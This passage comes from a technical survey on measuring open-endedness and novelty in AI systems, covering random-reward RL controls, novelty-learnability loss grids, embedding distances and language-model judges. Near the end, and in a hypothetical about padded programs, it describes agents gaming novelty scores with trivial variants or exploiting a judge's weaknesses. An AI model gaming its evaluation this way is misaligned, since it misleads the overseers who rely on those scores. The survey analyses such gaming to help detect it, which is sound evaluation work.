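A 2025 experiment applied the same idea to language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. With GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the weight of answer i is

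Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r stands for the rewards of all answers to the same problem. To build a control, researchers can replace the checker with a coin toss. The rewards then carry no information about which answers are correct, and the average weight of any answer is zero.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, made this comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Correct rewards added 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards added 21.4, almost three quarters as much. Even rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after all the models' training data was collected, correct rewards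 did clearly better, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Without the control, nearly everyone would have credited the 29.1-point gain to learning from correct answers. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues wrote that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help at all. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often writes Python code in its answers, although it can't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Making the model start with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

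The researchers suspected that the gains came from clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can raise the probability of a word. A typical limit is 20% above the old probability. An unlikely word can reach that limit, but a word with a probability of 85% can't, because it would need a probability of 102%. Random pushes up and down may therefore fail to cancel out, and training may strengthen whatever the model already tended to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the reliable gains disappeared.

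Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and accuracy often improved without clipping. They also saw gains in a stronger version of Llama, and argue that random rewards do less damage to models that already answer most problems correctly. Their formula for the expected damage is n(G − n)/G, where n of the G answers are correct. But this equals the whole push that correct answers would get from a perfect checker, so random rewards give correct answers no push on average. The argument may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

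Test contamination is another explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards produced steady gains but random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that random rewards shift the model towards retrieving stored answers.

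Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared published results with official and standardized evaluations and found that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had underestimated their models before training. A Graphcore Research blog post about the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, puts Qwen's proper starting score at 64.3%. From that score, the gain shrinks to 6.5 points with random rewards and 14.2 with correct rewards. Shao's team also reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt alone could add 19.4 points.

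Contamination and formatting can't account for everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two saved versions of the same OLMo model on identical answers with identical random rewards, then tested them on synthetic arithmetic. One version was saved at the end of general training and the other shortly after a more specialized stage began. When both trained on answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. When both trained on the later version's answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each model had already learned.

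The best of the 16 runs in one of these groups went from 13.5% to 80%, but the group's average gain was only 4.5 points. The average is the fairer figure for a control, because picking the best run by its test score means using the correct answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these studies, calls the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings. Contamination and poor prompting seem to explain much of the original Qwen result, while the OLMo experiment shows that random training can also bring out abilities a model already has. An assessor can benefit from the control without settling the question. On MATH-500, only the 7.7-point difference between random and correct rewards can count as evidence that Qwen learned from the correctness of its answers, and even this should be checked on fresh problems.

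The best comparison includes at least the original model with a good prompt, a copy trained on random rewards, and a copy trained on real ones. *TR-ICRL* (2026) made a similar comparison for a method in which a model revises its answers after reading reward messages in its prompt. Misleading messages produced worse results than the method's usual ones, but better results than the plain model. Some of the method's benefit therefore came from giving the model another chance to think, and anyone comparing it only with the plain model would have attributed that part to the rewards.

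## Testing whether outputs stay both new and learnable

A control run can show that selection shaped a system's outputs, but selection may continue long after an observer has nothing left to learn from them. An assessor therefore has to track the observer as well as the system. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

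### The two conditions

The observer sees the outputs in order and keeps a statistical model of them. Let ℓ(t, T) be its loss when it has seen the outputs up to time t and tries to predict the output at a later time T. The outputs are novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, if the observer stops learning at time t, then after every output comes another that is harder for it to predict. The outputs are learnable if

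for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so a longer history always makes a given output easier to predict. E stands for the average over chance, which one could estimate by running identical copies of the system. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) also averages over randomness in the observer.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another lab's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but reading each paper helps the student predict the next. The student ignores the font and pays attention to the method. In the definition, the loss function determines which features of an output count. The assessor has to choose it without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the real outputs and score an invented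 sequence that happens to pass.

### A grid of losses

The two inequalities translate into a procedure:

1. Choose the observer, its computing budget, the loss function and a set of checkpoints in the run.
2. For each checkpoint t, train a fresh observer on all the outputs up to t.
3. Freeze that observer and measure its loss on the outputs from every later checkpoint T.
4. Repeat with several random seeds, and with several copies of the run if the budget allows, and average the results.
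5. Arrange the averages in a grid. Novelty makes the losses rise along the rows, and learnability makes them fall down the columns.

The following invented figures are for a coding agent, in bits per character of program text.

| Observer trained up to | Round 200 | Round 300 | Round 400 | Round 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 100 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Round 200 | | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Round 300 | | | 2.2 | 2.8 |
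| Round 400 | | | | 2.3 |

The loss of the observer that stopped at round 100 rises from 2.0 to 3.5 on later programs. On the programs from round 500, the loss falls from 3.5 to 2.3 as the history gets longer. The outputs therefore meet both conditions, novelty and learnability, as far as the grid extends.

### Static, changing channels and noise that passes

Hughes and colleagues try their definition on two noisy televisions. One shows static. The other switches from time to time to a new channel that has nothing to do with the earlier ones. If each pixel has eight brightness levels, the grids might look like this, in bits per pixel:

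| Observer trained up to | Static, 300 | Static, 400 | Static, 500 | Channels, 300 | Channels, 400 | Channels, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 300 | | 3.0 | 3.0 | | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 400 | | | 3.0 | | | 3.9 |

The static is learnable at first because the observer has to find out that all eight levels are equally likely. Once it knows this, its loss stays at 3 bits, and later frames are no harder to predict. The rows are flat from the start because every frame comes from the same distribution.

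With the changing channels, the columns are level instead, because a longer history of past channels doesn't help to predict the next one. Whether this television counts as novel depends on the averaging. If every copy of the run shows the same sequence of channels, there may always be a harder one to come. If each copy draws its own channels, the averages even out across the columns and novelty disappears too.

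Mere repetition and useless variety, such as renamed variables, also fail, because they leave the rows level.

Some noise still gets through. Suppose every program from a coding agent ends in a comment of random characters, and the comment takes up a growing share of the file. A frozen observer's loss rises because random characters are harder to predict than code, while a longer history still helps predict the remaining code, so the grid could look just like the healthy one above. Averaging over copies of the run removes luck but leaves the noise in the loss. Hughes and colleagues, discussing agents that seek out surprise, suggest subtracting an estimate of the unavoidable uncertainty. For each column, the assessor could use the loss of an observer trained on plenty of other outputs from the same round. Subtracting that loss would stop the rows for the padded programs from rising.

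*TerraLingua* (2026) studied communities of language-model agents that create and build on shared artifacts. Two of its conditions produced a larger share of novel artifacts than the "Creative" condition, but their average complexity scores were lower (0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.73 for "Creative"). The paper also considers how far agents built on earlier artifacts, and attributes the extra novelty to noisier generation.

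### Novelty without learnability

An earlier definition, from *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023), requires only novelty. Under it, an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, the process will generate something after t that the observer regards as new. Television static passes this test if the observer compares frames pixel by pixel.

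Sigaud and colleagues point out that two trivial agents meet their definition, one whose goal is to count to ever higher numbers and one that aims for speeds ever closer to its maximum. To exclude such cases, they suggest using more demanding observers or requiring new kinds of goals as well as new goals. They also acknowledge that meeting their definition doesn't imply any progress in performance.

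The learnability condition excludes static, but the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues has a weakness like the one in the speed example. It sets no minimum for the increase in loss, so losses of 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.875 and so on would satisfy it forever without reaching 4. An assessor should check how much the loss rises along a row, not only whether it rises.

Sigaud and colleagues propose testing for open-endedness in practice by plotting the number of novel goals over time and extrapolating. If the curve approaches a constant, the agent isn't open-ended. They accept even logarithmic growth, where each tenfold increase in running time adds the same number of new goals. An agent could therefore pass while producing almost nothing new in any period an assessor could realistically observe.

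### AlphaGo, AdA and ROTATE

Hughes and colleagues apply their definition to existing systems by argument, without measuring a grid. Their first example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and they treat the successive versions from its training as the outputs. Expert players find these versions novel because AlphaGo wins with moves that professionals would rarely choose. The versions are also learnable, because people who study AlphaGo's play improve their results against it.

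The verdict depends on the observer. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy and judged each version by its win rate against it would never find one novel. An average player would eventually find the play too unusual to learn from. A system can also pass without having explored the whole game. Other researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

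The second example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its training draws on 25 billion possible tasks and favours those at the edge of its ability. Hughes and colleagues argue that a human observer keeps seeing new skills, in an order that makes sense. But they say novelty began to level off after about a month because the tasks weren't rich enough and the network was too small. They therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month.

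The evidence for that plateau is only a slowdown in test scores. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) reported in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that AdA still hadn't converged after about five weeks of training, one for a smaller "teacher" network and four for AdA itself. Improvement had slowed for every network size the team tested. Nobody measured how predictable AdA's new skills were to an observer.

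*ROTATE* (2025) applies the definition to a method for training an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each round generates a new teammate, and the agent is the observer. The loss is the agent's regret, the gap between what the teammate could achieve with its best possible partner and what it achieves with the agent. *ROTATE* argues that the method guarantees novelty because it trains each new teammate to maximize the current agent's regret.

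This argument doesn't establish the full condition, which requires teammates from later and later rounds to be harder for the same frozen agent. Each teammate in *ROTATE* targets only the agent of its own round. In most of the six tasks, the highest regret per round fell during training, and in one task it stayed below zero after the eighth round. As evidence of learnability, the paper cites rising scores with a fixed set of unseen test partners. These scores are good evidence that the agent became more capable, but they come from separate test partners, so they don't fill in the grid's columns.

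### Counting challenges that the system later solves

Some systems generate their own tasks, and for them there is a simpler test. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, evolved obstacle courses together with two-legged walking agents that learn to cross them. To measure progress, they counted the courses that met two conditions:

- When it first appears, the course is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against all the agents the run has produced so far.
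- The system eventually solves it.

A course gets credit only if existing agents can't already cross it easily and some agent eventually can. This excludes both copies of old courses and impossible ones. The two conditions closely resemble novelty and learnability, with the agents as observers and their scores in place of prediction loss.

Wang and colleagues compared the count for their system, Enhanced POET, with that for its predecessor, POET, which could build courses from only a few types of obstacle. POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, as they expected. Enhanced POET could generate much more varied terrain, and its count rose almost linearly through all 60,000 rounds, slowing slightly after 30,000. They think it slowed because harder courses take longer to learn, and they expect it to level off eventually because the terrain a walker can physically cross is limited.

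A separate experiment confirmed that the later courses were hard as well as different. The team chose 15 courses on which agents had started badly, taken from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. Standard training methods with the same computing budget solved some of the early courses but did far worse than Enhanced POET on the middle and late ones. Gradually raising the terrain from flat ground to its full height didn't close the gap.

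Still, the count can grow without any single agent becoming more versatile. Wang and colleagues observed that their agents tended to specialize in particular courses, so a rising count may reflect a larger collection of specialists. A coding agent that sets its own tasks can also raise the count by chance. If it solves a task 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The assessor should therefore count a task as solved only after repeated success.

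### Whether the new information is useful

Neither inequality measures performance, so, as with epiplexity, a coding agent could score well by inventing one programming notation after another without solving any more tasks. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make the more general objection that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring information that improves its results.

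They propose measuring how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. Their setting is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, as if pulling one arm of a slot machine, and receives a reward. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and r(θ, a) for the average reward of action a. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

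B(ρ) = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A for which E[r(θ, A)] ≥ ρ.

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since an exact minimum may not exist.) I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the environment and the chosen action, which measures how strongly the action depends on the environment. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the better arm. Guessing earns 0.5 on average and requires no information. Earning 1 every time requires the 1 bit that identifies the better arm, while earning 0.8 on average requires only about 0.28 bits.

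Zhu and Van Roy judge a whole run by converting the expected reward in each round into its bit-equivalent and averaging over the T rounds so far. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T.

An environment with a finite number of arms always fails the test. With ten arms, for example, identifying one takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so no reward can have a higher bit-equivalent. The total information an agent gains about the environment has no such limit. If each arm's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent sees it exactly, a single pull reveals infinitely many digits, almost none of which help the agent decide which arm to pull.

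Having infinitely many arms isn't enough to pass the test either. If their average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent after T rounds is at most log₂ T, because the agent can have tried at most T arms. That is about 20 bits after a million rounds. The average may keep growing, but far too slowly to pass.

The environment that passes, called the insatiable linear bandit, amounts to an endless row of switches. In each round, the agent turns on any finite set of them and sees only the total reward, plus some noise. Each switch adds a hidden amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 16% of the switches increase the reward, and turning on an unknown one lowers it by 1 on average. But an agent that knew the exact values of the first m switches could earn about 0.083m per round, and there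 are always more switches to learn about.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of expected reward in this environment requires at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information. They also construct an agent that learns about a growing block of switches, and prove that its total expected reward over T rounds grows at least in proportion to T². Its average reward per round and its average bit-equivalent therefore grow at least in proportion to T. An agent restricted to the first m switches can never exceed m bits.

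An environment can pass the test even if its rewards are bounded. In a variant that compresses the reward into the range from 0 to 1, the information an agent needs still grows without limit as its expected reward approaches 1. The lower bound on this information rises by about 6.6 bits when the expected reward goes from 0.999 to 0.9999. An environment can therefore be open-ended in this sense even though the improvements soon become too small to matter.

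The definition applies only to bandits, where actions don't change the situation the agent faces next, so it doesn't cover coding agents, whose edits do. Zhu and Van Roy name environments with changing states as the next step. Nobody could calculate a bit-equivalent for a real coding agent either, because that requires a probability for every possible version of the environment and a search over all ways of choosing an action. In practice, the assessor has to measure performance separately and check whether it improves along with novelty.

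### Observers, forgetting and finite runs

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness can be measured once the assessor settles on an observer. The observer could be a network that predicts raw outputs, a group of people, or a language model acting as judge. Comparing outputs by their embeddings takes fewer resources, but each of these methods would measure something different.

An observer with limited memory can make a learnable stream look unlearnable. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. Eventually the reader forgets what a derivative is, and an article about the chain rule becomes harder to follow despite the extra reading. Training a fresh observer on the full history for each row of the grid reduces this problem, but a small network may still be unable to retain everything. The assessor can check for forgetting by testing each observer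 on outputs from early in the run. If the loss on those outputs rises as the history gets longer, the problem is probably the observer's memory rather than the stream.

No finite run can confirm the inequalities, even with an ideal observer. Novelty requires a harder output after every output, and nothing follows the last output in a run, so every finite grid fails the literal condition. A level row doesn't refute novelty either, because a harder output might have appeared if the run had continued.

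Learnability has the opposite problem, because a single real exception refutes it and measured losses always fluctuate. Ten checkpoints give 120 comparisons between a shorter and a longer history. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of coming out wrong by luck, all 120 would come out right only about 0.2% of the time. Hughes and colleagues therefore offer a weaker condition, that the probability of a longer history failing to reduce the loss stays below some small δ. An assessor who uses this condition should report δ, the observer, the time horizon and how much the losses varied between repeated runs.

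## Scoring novelty and interest with embeddings, language models and people

Training a new observer for every checkpoint takes a lot of computation, and a short run may not produce enough outputs to train one. Many researchers therefore use existing observers, such as a pretrained neural network, a language model judge, or a person. These observers draw on far more knowledge than a network trained only on the run. But they don't learn from the run, so their scores reflect how unusual or interesting an output seems, and the assessor has to check separately whether the stream of outputs remains learnable.

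### Distance to the nearest earlier output

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained network assigns to a text or an image. Similar items get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual recipe for scoring novelty has three steps:

1. Embed every output with the same network.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the new output's vector and each earlier one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
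3. Subtract the highest similarity from 1:

   novelty(xᵢ) = 1 − max cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), over all j < i,

   where vᵢ is the vector of output xᵢ.

Suppose the earlier outputs have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new one has (0.8, 0.6). Its similarities to them are 0.8 and 0.6, so its novelty, measured as the distance to the nearest earlier output, is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An exact copy of the first output would score 0. If we used the average distance instead, the copy would score 0.5 and the new output only 0.3, so the copy would wrongly rank as more novel.

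The distance from an output to its nearest neighbour in the archive tends to shrink as the archive grows, because there are more candidates. A decline in this distance is therefore weak evidence that a system is running out of novelty, unless the assessor compares each output with a random sample of fixed size.

For equations and heuristics, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) measures distance without an embedding, by comparing the programs' outputs on a fixed grid of inputs. Renaming a variable therefore adds no novelty, while reversing a comparison sign usually does.

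### Searching for open-ended worlds

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used the recipe to search for interesting simulations. Their method, ASAL, embeds frames of a simulation with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The open-endedness score is the average, over time T, of

max cos(v_T, v_T′), over all T′ < T,

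where v_T is the vector of the frame at time T. Lower is better, because a low value means that frames keep looking unlike anything before them.

They scored all 262,144 "life-like" cellular automata, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and its number of live neighbours. Conway's Game of Life came in the top 5%. This is encouraging, but it is only one known example, and about 13,000 rules are in that top 5%. They left neural cellular automata out of this search because they suspected that such flexible systems might produce no meaningful structure. An assessor would particularly like to know how well the score works on such systems.

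In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) later tested the same 262,144 rules for self-replication, an important property in artificial life. In 20,152 of them, small patterns kept multiplying. A score based on appearance could miss this, because a grid that fills up with copies may look much the same from frame to frame.

In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) added a second model that watches the simulation and proposes what it should turn into next. They scored novelty as 1 minus the similarity. Over eight rounds, the average score rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 when the simulation had to match only the latest proposal, and by 0.002 ± 0.004 when it had to match the whole series. In one run, the second model proposed "fragment" four times in a row.

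### Asking a language model what is interesting

Distance doesn't measure whether a difference is worth having. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a language model to judge this. They were training agents on large sets of tasks and favouring tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. Such a method can keep selecting trivial variants indefinitely, so they used GPT-3, and later GPT-4, to predict which tasks people would find interesting to learn next. They cut the chance of selecting tasks that the model labelled boring to about a thousandth.

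The OMNI experiments in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. The agent trained with OMNI learned 82 tasks, including 14 of the 15 interesting ones. Without the language model, it learned 55 tasks, including 9 interesting ones. With random task selection, it learned 4, including 3 interesting ones.

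OMNI also beat the other methods when the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", or combinations of interesting tasks. This is good evidence that a language model can filter out the kinds of useless variety that the researchers planted, but weaker evidence that it would recognize a valuable discovery nobody had foreseen.

A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), handles archives too long to fit in a prompt. It first retrieves the archived tasks most similar to a new one, then prompts a language model to judge whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The retrieval uses a distance measure, which takes less compute than the language model's judgment.

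### A hundred rounds of automated research

A novelty count depends heavily on which ideas are treated as the same. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models 100 rounds each on Karpathy's *autoresearch* task and counted new ideas in two ways. The looser count treated an idea as new if no earlier round had changed the same variables to the same values. The stricter count required a variable, or a combination of variables, that no earlier round had changed. Trying a third learning rate, for example, is new only under the looser count.

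| Model | Edits kept | New exact settings | New variable or combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 91% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 84% | 31% |
| GLM-5.2 | 23% | 90% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 96% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 96% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 24% | 96% | 42% |

Comparing exact settings makes almost everything look new and the models look alike. The models differ on the stricter count, which compares the variables they changed. GPT-5.5 changed the same variables as in the previous round 64 times, including 13 rounds in a row, while DeepSeek V4 Pro returned 60 times to variables it had stopped changing.

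Ideas with a new variable or combination made up 37.0% of the total and produced 62.8% of the improvement. When the loop kept such an idea, the loss fell by 0.001362 bits per byte on average, compared with 0.000449 for kept ideas that were new only in their exact settings. The starting loss was 0.993123.

Timing may explain part of this. Nearly every variable is new at the start of a run, when easy improvements are still available. A fairer test would compare ideas from the same stretch of rounds.

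Across models, the share of ideas with a new variable or combination correlated with the final improvement at r = 0.788 (p = 0.063). With only six data points, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one. This was also the strongest of four correlations the team tested.

It is also unclear how much of each kept gain is noise. Training the same file twice with different random seeds gives slightly different losses, and Zhao and colleagues report no repeat runs. If the losses had a standard deviation of 0.0004, a useless edit would beat one earlier run of equal quality half the time. When it did, its apparent gain would average about 0.00045, as much as the kept ideas with new exact settings achieved.

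But luck can't easily explain how many edits the models kept. If all 100 edits were useless, only about four would beat every score before them, but the models kept between 22 and 28. Many of the kept edits probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. Luck would inflate both averages, so the threefold gap between them is harder to attribute to luck than either average alone. Rerunning every kept edit with several seeds would show which ones brought no real improvement.

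The team also tried to measure whether ideas were new to the world, and scored four models at 85% to 94%. Their test counted an idea as new unless the model's reasoning attributed it to a specific outside source, so an idea borrowed without acknowledgment would also count as new.

### Agreement with human annotators

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*. Three annotators rated 300 solutions that agents had written for machine-learning competitions, from 0 for a routine change to 4 for a complete rethinking of the problem. They judged each solution against the earlier ones in the same run, and agreed fairly well with each other (Krippendorff's α of 0.724, where 1 is perfect agreement).

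| Automatic score | Rank correlation with the annotators |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, as judge | 0.544 |
| Distance to nearest earlier solution | 0.637 |
| Average distance to earlier solutions | 0.503 |
| Share of concepts not seen before | 0.508 |
| Cost of adding the solution to a similarity graph | −0.329 |

The graph score had the wrong sign because it increased with every link to a similar earlier solution, so the most familiar solutions scored highest. The nearest distance did better than the average distance, as the two-vector example suggests. GPT-5 did best, with a correlation of 0.732, but that still leaves many individual solutions out of order.

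These scores are safer for comparing whole systems than single outputs. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found that judge and embedding scores for novelty correlated at 0.91 across generation methods, but warns against treating them as interchangeable for single outputs.

Human ratings of novelty can be mixed up with judgments of overall quality. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) studied papers that reviewers for a machine-learning conference had agreed were very high or very low in novelty. Those ratings matched the decision to accept or reject the paper at least 93.5% of the time. One automatic system's scores correlated with the technical novelty ratings at 0.69, but the correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone, apparently because the scores reflected general quality. Asking annotators to compare a solution only with earlier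 ones in its run, as Bhushan and colleagues did, probably reduces this problem.

Even a perfect novelty score wouldn't measure usefulness. Bhushan and colleagues also compared solutions with hundreds or thousands of public human ones, on a similar scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42, against 0.74 for gold-medal notebooks, yet only 21.25% of its runs reached medal level. Within runs, changes in novelty had almost no correlation with changes in performance. As a check, the team scored solutions written for a different competition, and these averaged 2.39. The agents scored well below that, which the team takes as a sign that their novelty isn't aimless, but the result also means that ranking by novelty alone would favor solutions to the wrong problem.

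### What the scores pick up instead of novelty

*GENIE* (2026) tested whether existing scores respond to content or to wording. Language models rewrote 100 stories, changing one feature at a time, such as the plot or setting, and also paraphrased them. A good score should change when the plot changes but not when the story is only paraphrased. The table shows how much each score changed, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

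| Score | New plot | New setting | New perspective | Paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.03 |
| Embedding distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Compression with gzip | 0.01 | 1.08 | −0.19 | 1.25 |
| Creativity Index | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| LitBench | −0.33 | −0.48 | −0.87 | −0.94 |

Scores from compression and the Creativity Index, which looks for word sequences shared with other texts, shifted most when only the wording changed. NoveltyBench groups responses that would be equally useful to a reader, and seems to respond to the most visible features of the text. LitBench, which predicts which story readers would prefer, gave lower scores to stories after every kind of edit, probably because the rewritten stories were more awkward. *GENIE* uses a statistical test to class embedding distance as robust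 to paraphrasing, but a paraphrase still changed the distance twice as much as a new plot did.

GENIE's own score is based on comparing the answers to a fixed set of questions about each story, such as where it takes place. Its results are impressive, but the test favored it because the edits changed the features its questions cover. The experiment also used only fiction.

Liu and Zhai obtained a more favourable result for embeddings by adding texts to a collection of earlier papers. When they added a paraphrase of the paper under test, a score based on distance to the nearest text fell for 99% of papers, because the paraphrase was closer than any earlier paper. The distance to a paraphrase still isn't zero, so a system that keeps rewording one idea still scores as slightly novel each time. An assessor can paraphrase some outputs, measure how far the paraphrases are from the originals, and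 ignore distances of that size.

The nearest-distance score often missed subtler overlap. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the collection lowered the paper's score in only 25% of these cases, because some other paper was usually nearer. Some language-model judges did worse than the distance score on easy cases. One system lowered its rating for only 28% of papers when an exact copy was in the collection.

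Programs can differ superficially in even more ways. *CreativeBench* (2026) identifies renamed variables, formatting and comments as threats to its novelty score. It standardizes spacing and strips comments before comparing sequences of characters. Handling renamed variables requires a further step, such as substituting the standard names used before compression or comparing what the programs do.

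The choice of embedding also determines which differences can affect the score. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) warns that embeddings can confuse content with style, and avoids comparing texts from different model families because the family usually accounts for most of the distance between their embeddings. If a coding agent switches to another language model halfway through a run, the novelty score may therefore jump even if the agent produces no new ideas.

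### Agents on a social network

In a long run with many agents, an assessor also has to ask where the novelty comes from. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that human users set up and steer. They embedded posts and comments by 30,076 regularly active agents from January to June 2026. For each agent in each week, they measured how far apart the agent's own posts were on average, and how far each post was from the nearest posts by other agents.

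The agents' output narrowed over their first four weeks. The distance between an agent's own posts fell by 0.013 per week, from roughly 0.5. The distance to other agents fell by only 0.0024 per week, and that decline was less certain when the team compared agents of different ages within the same week. Neither measure declined for Reddit users, whose own posts were also much more varied, at 0.79 compared with 0.49 for agents. Only 65% of agents observed for at least four weeks became less varied, and 12.7% of all agents ranked in the top fifth on both measures.

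Interviews with 11 users and a survey of 53 suggest that people supplied some of the lasting variety. One user broadened an agent's focus from food prices to finance after noticing that it kept responding to the same things. Another fed an agent theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs. In the survey, 39.4% of users with more varied agents had altered the model settings, tools or information sources in their most recent change, compared with 5.9% of users with less varied agents. Users with more varied agents didn't intervene significantly more often.

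How much of the novelty came from people is unknown. The researchers chose interviewees by their agents' scores, the underlying language models differed between agents and changed over time, and Moltbook doesn't record whether users wrote or edited posts. If a system is supposed to be open-ended without human help, an assessor should log every human contribution and compare the run with a copy that receives none.

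### Shared blind spots and optimised scores

A judge model trained on much the same text as the generator may rate the same things as novel. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) describes an art agent that combines concepts, turns them into images and uses nearest-distance novelty as feedback. GPT-4o repeated 59.0% of its concepts from its other runs when it chose from a fixed list, and 74.3% when it chose freely. Comparing outputs only with earlier ones from the same run would have hidden this repetition.

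Human raters could also miss that many runs draw on the same few ideas, because comparing two images at a time gave them no way to see it. Their originality ratings showed no significant difference between GPT-4o's concepts and those of art students.

Bhushan and colleagues tested GPT-5 for bias towards its own work, using DeepSeek V3.2 as a neutral judge, and found none. The test would detect favouritism by one model, but not a blind spot shared by both judges, because their scores would still agree. An assessor can look for shared blind spots by mixing old ideas in unfamiliar wording into the outputs being judged, and by having people with different backgrounds rate some of the outputs the judges rejected.

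Scores also become unreliable when a system optimises them. Zhang and colleagues identify this problem as Goodhart's law and give the example of an agent that scores well on novelty by producing many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. They propose language-model judges as a solution, but a system trained against a judge can learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses too.

ASAL illustrates a milder version of the problem. Kumar and colleagues plotted a simulation selected with CLIP against one selected by comparing pixels, and found that the CLIP one kept moving into new regions while the other converged. But they drew the plot in CLIP's embedding space, which favored the simulation selected with CLIP. A fairer check would use an embedding that played no part in the search, along with ratings from people who don't know which method produced which output. If the score used in the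 search keeps rising while the independent ones stay flat, the system is probably raising its score without producing more novel or interesting outputs.

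## Scoring learning progress on data the system cannot choose

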